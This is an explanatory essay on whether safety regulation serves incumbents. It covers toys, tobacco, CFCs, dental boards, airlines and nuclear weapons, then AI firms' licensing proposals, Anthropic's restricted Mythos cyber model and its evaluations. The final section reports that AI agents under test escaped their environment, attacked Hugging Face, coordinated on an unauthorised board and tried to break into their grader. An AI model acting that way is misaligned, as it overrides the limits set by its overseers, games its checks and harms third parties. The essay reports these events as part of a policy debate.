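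Toy recalls fell from 172 in fiscal year 2008 to 34 in 2011, and those involving lead fell from 19 to 4. This is encouraging, but companies had also tightened their controls after the scandal. Mattel had no lead recalls between 2007 and 2009, when its laboratories were approved, so the approval can't explain its improvement. Recalls also cover only the dangerous products that someone finds, and they don't measure how many children are harmed. No one seems to have measured whether firewalled laboratories miss more violations than independent ones.

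### Tobacco

In the 1990s Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, joined other tobacco companies in suing the FDA over its first attempt to regulate cigarettes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA lacked that authority, and Philip Morris then began to campaign for a law granting it. Congress gave the FDA the authority in June 2009, when cigarettes were killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

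Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone of the University of California, San Francisco, used millions of pages of internal documents that litigation had forced Philip Morris to release to find out why the company had changed its position on regulation. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) summarises their findings. Philip Morris wanted to look like a responsible maker of a risky product that informed adults chose to use. Its poor reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. It planned to divide public health groups and to set itself apart from other tobacco companies. Its market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

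The documents also concern lawsuits. In 1998 the company's lawyers outlined a system in which the government would keep adults informed of the inherent risks of smoking and adults would accept them. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, took this to mean that the company hoped to shift responsibility for smokers' illnesses away from itself. Philip Morris had planned for years before the law passed, and PR Watch's *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?* dates the company's internal Regulatory Strategy Project to 1999.

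The company was fairly open about wanting a better image. Mark Berlind, a lawyer for its parent company Altria, said in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* that supporting the bill would strengthen the company's reputation as the "most responsible" cigarette manufacturer. He presented this as a result of reducing harm, but in the internal documents the company's image is a goal in its own right.

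#### "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Competitors fought the bill. Oneindia (2007) reported that R.J. Reynolds, which makes Camel, called it the most anti-competitive bill in decades, and that critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They objected mainly to the limits on advertising. If nobody can advertise, customers tend to stay with the brand they know, and Philip Morris had 50.4% of the American market in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. An analyst quoted by Oneindia thought Reynolds feared that Camel would be stuck with a share of about 10%.

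The law also exempted products already on sale on 15 February 2007 from needing approval before sale. Marlboro could therefore stay on the market, while a company generally needed the FDA's approval to sell a new product, even one that might be less harmful. The law barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, and stopped states from setting their own product standards. It also gave tobacco manufacturers and growers three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

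Glantz and colleagues did not regard all of these as serious defects. They did not think the bar on eliminating nicotine gave the industry a fundamental advantage, and they praised the larger warning labels, the limits on marketing to young people, and the return of states' power to restrict cigarette advertising. But earlier bargains made them fear that health groups had given away too much in exchange. In 1965 the industry accepted warning labels in return for a ban on state and local controls over advertising, and it later used the labels as a defence in court. In 1970 it accepted the end of cigarette advertising on television and radio, which also ended the free anti-smoking messages that stations had been required to broadcast. By contrast, campaigners won smoke-free flights despite fierce industry opposition.

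The health groups that supported the bill thought they could not get one passed if Philip Morris opposed it. They and the company formed the kind of coalition that Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, versions of the bill passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008 but did not become law. Glantz and colleagues believed that the 2008 election had made a tougher law possible, but nobody can test that now.

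In September 2009 Reynolds, Lorillard and other companies, but not Philip Morris, sued to overturn the rules on advertising, marketing and labelling. *RJR, Other Tobacco Companies Go To Court to Evade Regulation by FDA* (Myers, 2009) is the response of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had supported the law. The courts upheld most of the law but struck down a ban on colour and pictures in most cigarette advertising, so the competitors regained some of their ability to attract Marlboro smokers. Ten years after the law passed, Philip Morris still sold about half of American cigarettes.

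The approval rules affected newcomers more once the FDA extended them to e-cigarettes in 2016. By the end of 2024, every e-cigarette with FDA authorisation belonged to a large tobacco group. Small makers had submitted applications for millions of flavoured products, and the FDA rejected most of them, usually for lack of evidence that the products helped adult smokers enough to outweigh their appeal to children. That reason is legitimate, but large companies can pay for the necessary studies far more easily. The rules also failed to keep out unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes from China, which sold very widely.

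Weiss (2024) makes the opposite accusation to Glantz's. *The Regulatory Capture of FDA Tobacco Policy* argues that anti-smoking groups captured the FDA and drew it away from harm reduction, the policy of encouraging smokers to switch to less dangerous products. Both accusations could be true, since Philip Morris could have shaped the statute and campaigners could have influenced the agency that later applied it.

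Adult smoking fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, but it had already been falling for decades, and a large rise in the federal cigarette tax took effect two months before the law passed. The best evidence that the law itself reduced smoking comes from its ban on sweet and fruit-flavoured cigarettes. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the ban made adolescents 17% less likely to smoke, although some moved to cigars or to menthol cigarettes, which the law exempted. The FDA was slow to use its most powerful authority and did not propose a limit on nicotine until January 2025.

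### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

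DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. It also researched substitutes, but cut back in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. Meanwhile, DuPont helped lead the industry's opposition to further limits.

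In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following year DuPont supported international limits on CFCs. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. But in early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. About three weeks later, after an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

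DuPont had commercial reasons for preferring a treaty limiting CFCs. Environmental groups had sued to make the American government regulate the chemicals, and an American law would have left foreign producers free to undersell DuPont, while a worldwide limit would bind them too. A treaty would also create a market for substitutes, where DuPont's large research budget gave it an advantage. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and fierce competition kept their price down.

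James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported regulation in order to profit from the change. Edward Parson doubted in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that a lead in substitutes explained the company's decision. DuPont had no secret replacement ready in 1986, and its British competitor ICI was producing the main substitute for car air conditioning at about the same time. DuPont's statements fit a mixture of motives. It gave up CFCs very soon after the evidence of ozone loss worsened, at a time when it could expect to sell substitutes.

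The treaty also brought existing producers a windfall. The American government divided production rights for the shrinking supply of CFCs based on each company's 1986 production, so newcomers got no share and prices rose. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover some of that profit for the public. Smaller producers had less money for research into substitutes, and customers had to replace or adapt their equipment.

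Governments soon strengthened the treaty, and industrial countries ended almost all production of CFCs by 1996. Poorer countries had more time and received money to help them switch. A United Nations scientific panel reported in January 2023 that the ozone layer was recovering. If countries keep to the treaty, ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without controls, but the benefit would still be very large if the model were badly wrong.

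Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce these as well, with support from Honeywell and Chemours, a spin-off of DuPont's chemicals business. Both held patents on the next generation of refrigerants.

### Why famous cases can mislead

DuPont probably gained at least as much from the ozone treaty as Philip Morris did from the tobacco law, yet the treaty prevented a disaster. A sponsor's profit is therefore a poor guide to how much the public benefits. The public can also benefit from a law overall but lose from one of its provisions, as it did with the toy law. Congress could have kept the limits on lead without letting large companies test their own toys, or it could have helped small makers from the start.

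Philip Morris may look more cynical than the others partly because lawsuits made its internal files public. No comparable archive shows what Mattel's executives said to each other about the firewall provision, so the case against Mattel depends on what it asked for and what it received.

These cases also can't show how often companies capture safety laws. Historians and journalists write about a law because someone made a fortune from it or because it prevented a catastrophe. Suppose a country passed 1,000 safety laws and companies captured 50 of them, or 5%. If writers covered 20 of the captured laws and only five of the other 950, 80% of the laws they covered would be captured ones. The cases could also understate capture if companies that captured laws kept their influence secret.

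All of these measures also took effect with the support of a large company. They therefore exclude bills that large companies backed but that failed, and laws that passed over their objections, such as the ban on smoking in aircraft. To estimate how common capture is, a researcher would have to start with every safety bill introduced in some period and decide how to recognise capture before looking at who profited.

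## What happened when a profession or a state took exclusive control for safety?

Philip Morris and DuPont depended on legislators who could have refused them. A licensed profession often has an easier time, because the state has already let its members decide who may practise. A government can reserve a technology for itself or choose which companies may use it. Dentists in North Carolina, the federal board that controlled American airlines and the countries with atomic bombs all held this kind of power and cited safety.

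### The dentists and the kiosks

In North Carolina, a State Board of Dental Examiners licenses dentists. When the dispute over teeth whitening reached the courts, the board had eight members. The state's dentists elected six, who had to be practising dentists themselves. Hygienists elected the seventh, and the governor appointed the eighth to represent consumers. State law gave no public official a way to remove an elected member.

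Dentists in the state began whitening teeth with peroxide in the 1990s, and by 2003 mall kiosks, spas and salons were doing it too. The newcomers usually charged $100 to $150 a session, according to the FTC, while dentists charged $300 or more. Dentists complained to the board. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in the Supreme Court's 2015 opinion that most of them objected mainly to the low prices and few mentioned harm to customers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in those years had earned substantial fees from whitening.

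A dentist ran the board's investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters to 29 providers and manufacturers, many warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also asked eleven mall operators not to rent space to the kiosks and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn salons. After these actions, the newcomers stopped whitening teeth.

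The board's letters got rid of the kiosks without a court ruling. The board had no authority to order anyone outside the profession to stop anything. It could ask a court for an injunction or refer a case to a prosecutor, but then it would have had to prove that whitening counted as dentistry. It could argue that state law reserved the removal of "stains, accretions or deposits" for dentists, but no North Carolina court had accepted that argument for whitening, and shops sold peroxide strips for home use.

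#### Was whitening dangerous?

Commissioner Rosch, in *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, reviewed the evidence for a unanimous FTC in 2011. The board relied on four reports, over several years, of injury from teeth whitening by non-dentists. Nobody had investigated or medically documented two of them. In the third, a dentist found bone loss and infection unrelated to the whitening. Rosch found the fourth "somewhat more compelling", but the injuries did not appear permanent and an earlier condition might have caused them. An expert testified that people had used such whitening products more than a million times in twenty years. The board's own dental expert knew of no scientific evidence that non-dentists had injured anyone.

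The dates also hurt the board's case. It sent its first letter in January 2006, more than two years before it received its first report of an injury in February 2008.

Barbara Milano Keenan, one of the appeals judges who ruled against the board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* in 2013, did not doubt that it had wanted to stop an unsafe practice. She cited customers with bleeding or "chemically burned" gums, teeth-whitening kiosks without running water, and staff who worked without gloves or masks. These are mostly hygiene problems, and a rule requiring gloves, a sink and some training would probably have dealt with them while leaving the kiosks open. But the board never issued a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have had to review.

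#### Who may decide?

Federal antitrust law generally gives states immunity when they restrict competition, and the board claimed that immunity as a state agency. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. Kennedy held that if a controlling number of a board's decision-makers actively compete in the market it regulates, the board is immune only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be an active competitor in that market, must review the substance of the board's decisions as well as the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change them. The possibility of a review is not enough.

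Kennedy wrote, without accusing the dentists of bad faith, that ethical standards and private motives can blend in ways that practitioners themselves find hard to notice. The Fourth Circuit (2013) had ruled against the board on the narrower ground that its dentists were chosen by other dentists. Judge Keenan thought a board chosen by state officials would have had a much stronger case, but under Kennedy's rule dentists appointed by officials need supervision too.

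North Carolina could still reserve teeth whitening for dentists if the state itself made that decision. The FTC (2011) also let the state's dental board continue to investigate providers, take them to court and say that it thought a method was illegal.

The president of the American Medical Association called the appeals court's ruling "deeply flawed" in American Medical News (2013) and feared that states would find it harder to protect patients. The association's members sit on similar boards, so they had an interest in the outcome. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent was stronger. He pointed out that accountants would be less tempted than dentists to favour dentists, but would also know much less about dentistry. He called the majority's test for capture crude, because capture happens in many ways and the test depends only on whether board members compete in the market. A board of retired dentists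 might pass it and still favour the profession. However, a judge can apply the test without having to determine anyone's motives.

#### What licensing does to prices and quality

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied licensing in many trades using records from a large online platform for home improvement services. Customers cared more about a professional's reviews and prices than about whether the platform had verified a licence. Farronato and colleagues also found less competition and higher prices in states that licensed a trade more strictly, but customers there gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again.

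Comparing states provides weaker evidence than an experiment would, because states with stricter rules may also differ in other ways. Ratings are also a poor measure of safety, since a customer can give an electrician five stars without seeing the wiring.

Studies of health avoid that problem, and their results are mixed. In 2000 Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the teeth of new Air Force recruits and found that recruits from states with stricter dental licensing did not have healthier teeth, although dental care there cost more. But Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated that licensing American midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%. Many midwives of that period had little formal training, so even a basic requirement could save lives, while making an existing requirement stricter may achieve much less.

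### The airlines

Airlines in the 1930s had frequent crashes and heavy losses. They argued that unrestrained competition would make both worse, because an airline that cut its fares too far would be tempted to save on maintenance. Their argument was one reason for the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which put routes, fares and entry under federal control. Another reason, according to FindLaw (1998), was that the young industry seemed to need protection and subsidy to develop.

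The sixteen trunk airlines flying in 1938 kept their routes, and, as Stigler complained, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) never let another company join them. It refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service before the mid-1970s, while mergers reduced the sixteen to about ten. The CAB licensed some small regional airlines after World War II, but at first mainly for short routes that fed passengers to the trunk lines.

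Responsibility for safety gradually moved to separate agencies. From 1940 another agency certified aircraft and pilots, although the CAB still wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later Congress gave safety regulation to what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in 1967 it moved accident investigation to the National Transportation Safety Board. A new airline then needed the FAA's approval to fly and the CAB's permission to compete, and the FAA had no say in how many companies served a route.

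California provided a test of whether an airline needed the CAB's protection to be safe. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew only within the state, so the CAB did not control its fares or routes, but federal safety rules still applied. In the mid-1970s, its flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost less than half as much as flights between Boston and Washington, which are only slightly farther apart. It had no fatal crash from its start in 1949 until September 1978, when one of its jets hit a small plane over San Diego and 144 people died. One airline's record proves little about safety, because crashes are rare, but Pacific Southwest had combined low fares with safe flying for almost thirty years.

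#### After 1978

Congress voted in October 1978 to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The FAA's safety requirements stayed in force. The economist Alfred Kahn later reported that accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20 to 45% below their average in the years before deregulation, depending on the measure. Kahn had campaigned for deregulation as the board's chairman, so he was defending his own work. Accident rates had also been falling for decades as jets replaced propeller aircraft and navigation improved. His figures suggest that opening the market did not stop this progress, but they don't show that competition made flying safer.

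The argument of 1938 also had some evidence behind it. In a 1990 study of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, and that the pattern was strongest among the smaller ones. A regulator can respond by inspecting an airline more often when it loses money, which costs the public much less than guaranteeing every established airline a profit.

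Extra inspections only help if the safety agency acts on what it finds. ValuJet, a low-fare airline founded in 1993, grew quickly. In February 1996 an FAA office recommended that the agency consider recertifying the airline, but the agency let it keep flying. In May a ValuJet plane caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had wrongly packed oxygen generators that went into the hold, and investigators also faulted ValuJet and the FAA. The law required the FAA to promote air travel as well as make it safe until Congress removed the duty to promote later that year.

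A separate safety agency can still depend too much on an established company. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Deregulation also left some obstacles for new airlines, because established ones held many of the gates and landing slots at crowded airports.

Separating safety regulation from economic regulation gave each decision a clearer test. The FAA could judge whether a new airline was safe without considering whether its low fares would hurt an older one. Anyone who proposes to regulate AI like aircraft would therefore need to specify whether the new agency should resemble the FAA, which regulated safety, or the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes.

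### The atomic bomb

#### Who should go first?

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the country at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines, and license the safer uses. Most of the plan came from a government report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to the Energy Department history at OSTI, Baruch's main change was to demand "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council.

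The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether international control or disarmament should come first. Under the American plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, but only after each stage of international control was in place, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before negotiating a system of control.

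The Soviet Union had a serious objection. It would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and could threaten to use them. Even after the plan's last stage, American scientists would have known how to build bombs. A parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand summarises the debate, in which critics complained that the plan "postponed everything essential".

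But the Soviet order of steps would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before any inspector could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, as either a self-interested or a merely cautious government would have. Smaller steps by both sides at once might have narrowed the disagreement.

A better timetable might not have secured an agreement. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think one was possible or even desirable. Their scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The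 plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Unlike AT&T, which never offered to give up its control over telephone equipment, the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. But the plan set no date by which the United States had to give up its last bomb, which made the offer less valuable to the Soviet Union.

#### One agency with two jobs

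In August 1946 Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the country's nuclear material, and information about it was secret unless the commission released it. These powers were exceptional for peacetime, and the danger was real. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors under licence and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards.

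The two duties soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own committee of safety experts advised that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. Labour unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the companies would still need the AEC's approval to run the reactor. The reactor started up in 1963. Three years later a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted. No one was hurt, so the accident doesn't prove that the AEC took an unreasonable risk. But the public had good reason to distrust a safety decision by an agency that wanted the reactor built.

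In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons. Many of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulators.

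More recent critics have accused the NRC of the opposite fault, being too cautious. An agency responsible only for safety gets the blame for an accident but not for the cleaner electricity people go without when it refuses or delays a reactor. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Congress left the decision on each reactor with the NRC, which does not build or sell reactors.

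#### Five countries and everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 join without giving up their weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they must let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they are entitled to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for it.

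In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called the arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "nuclear apartheid". His complaint was accurate, though he was also defending India's own arsenal. India had never joined the treaty and had just tested several bombs. The five countries that kept their weapons under the treaty are also the permanent members of the Security Council, where each can veto action against itself. Together they have far fewer warheads than in the mid-1980s, when the world had about 70,000, but roughly 12,000 remain worldwide and China is building more.

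The treaty's defenders point to how few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. More than sixty years later, nine do: the original five, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and also joined.

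The treaty may not be the only reason more countries didn't build nuclear weapons. Bombs are expensive, American protection made them less necessary for countries such as Japan and West Germany, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Countries that didn't want a bomb were also the most willing to promise not to build one. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this last problem in a 2016 statistical study, and still concluded the treaty had made countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

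If that is right, the treaty protects a privileged group but also makes most other countries safer, because a country without the bomb benefits from its neighbours' promise not to build one either. Letting every country have the bomb would treat them equally but would be far more dangerous, and the countries that already have it refuse to accept a ban for all. The five can therefore fairly claim that limiting new arsenals serves the public. Keeping their own weapons indefinitely needs a separate argument, usually that nuclear weapons deter attack, and other countries could make the same argument for themselves.

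The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons lost the chance to let it expire if the five failed to disarm. Among other promises, these countries received a commitment to complete a ban on nuclear tests. Governments finished negotiating that ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

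## What is the case against the leading AI companies, and how do they answer?

Critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of acting like the five nuclear powers, which kept a weapon that they asked other countries to give up. The two companies warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they build it anyway and propose rules that might stop others from catching up. The charge fits some of their proposals much better than others.

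### From GPT-2 to licences

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. Sceptics thought OpenAI was advertising its model by calling it dangerous. In August two graduate students published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. ProMarket has since cited GPT-2 as a case of AI firms "crying wolf". But OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment, and it had no product on sale that the delay could protect.

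In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models, when his company, OpenAI, was already selling the best-known one. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in June that licensing would concentrate the industry and make it more fragile, since one flaw in a widely used model would affect every product built on it. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying" that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software. Both men had interests of their own, since Meta published its models' weights and Ng invested in AI start-ups.

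OpenAI's leaders had already written that companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" should not need a licence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied to Ng that a plot by large companies would not explain why he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His example shows that some of the fear was honest, but it doesn't justify requiring a licence.

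Congress never created the agency, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". His reversal is hard to explain whether he had wanted the licence for safety or to keep rivals out, because he gave up on it while the models were becoming more capable and before it could block any competitor.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic instead gave access to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code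 for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket that the project risked breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Google could repair its browser with Mythos while competing browser makers waited, and CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security firms lacked. If Anthropic later released the model, attackers could use it against the companies left out. The members would also share technical information and "best practices", which might help them align their behaviour in other ways. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not on the list, and Singh could not tell how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

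Singh described legal risks but did not claim that the members had made an unlawful deal. American law usually lets a single company choose its customers, so proving a boycott would require evidence that the members had agreed to keep others out. The worry about shared information is better supported, because Anthropic itself announced the sharing. Singh wanted Anthropic to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. Officials could then limit what the members shared and how long their exclusive access lasted. The department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

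Anthropic's main answer was that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing such a model. It also expected the advantage to be brief, predicting in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That month it gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In October it opened three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for. Access was therefore much less exclusive after six months, although Anthropic still decided who got it.

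#### How dangerous was Mythos?

The best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that doesn't sell AI models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos solved 73% of them. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's next-best model.

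Nobody was defending the simulated network, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected systems once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also substantially exceeded the institute's forecast, which already had these abilities doubling every 4.7 months.

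The record on repairs is less impressive. In May, Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that Mythos rated as serious. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but only 62.4% to be serious. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Volunteers maintain much of this software, some of whom asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

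Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, looked again after almost five months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 that Anthropic claimed to have found. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, and he could not reconcile the two figures. Of the flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

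The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Mozilla's experience, as Anthropic reports it, suggests otherwise. The browser maker fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Schneier's objection that Anthropic asks people to trust figures it won't explain is stronger.

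The slow repairs partly support the restriction, because attackers could have used a public Mythos to find thousands of unfixed flaws. But they also make it harder to argue that a closed group would fix the world's software in time. Neither point explains why small security firms had to wait for access when CrowdStrike did not.

### Testing AI models like aircraft

In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the American government treat the most powerful models somewhat as the FAA treats aircraft. A government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the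 release of a model that presented an unacceptable risk, but the proposal did not extend that power to training.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, was already Anthropic's best-known critic. In October 2025 he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called this "perplexing" and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would benefit everyone. In August 2026 Sacks called the testing plan a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, he said that the Federal Aviation Administration and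 the Food and Drug Administration take years to approve a product. He predicted that China would win and that the system would become "pure regulatory capture".

Sacks makes a good point about delay. Developers replace their models every few months, so if testing took a year, models would be out of date by the time they were approved. A company with an approved model could keep selling it while a challenger waited, as AT&T did while Hush-A-Phone waited for its ruling. But AT&T judged its competitors' devices itself, whereas Anthropic would have to wait for approval like everyone else. Amodei also wanted to limit the government's role to the four dangers and to guard against political favouritism. He mentioned no deadline for a decision, though one would have answered Sacks more directly.

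*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, argues that a large company can easily afford an audit while a start-up cannot, so approval based on model size would suit Anthropic. But a start-up whose model fell below the threshold would not need approval, and, as with other size exemptions, the burden would fall hardest on companies just above the threshold. The column has a better argument about Meta, whose published models it calls the competitor "most exposed". An order to withdraw a model would come too late once its weights were published, so officials might have to be stricter with open-weight models before release, even if every developer took the same test.

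### The attack on Hugging Face

By September Amodei had concluded that tests before release were not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the development of more capable models. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July agents run by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

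OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped the closed test environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to break into the program grading them. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training. The firm calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

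Amodei acknowledged that the July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He has a stake in the subject, and this is only a forecast, but the July attack did happen, which makes it hard to argue that companies invented the danger.

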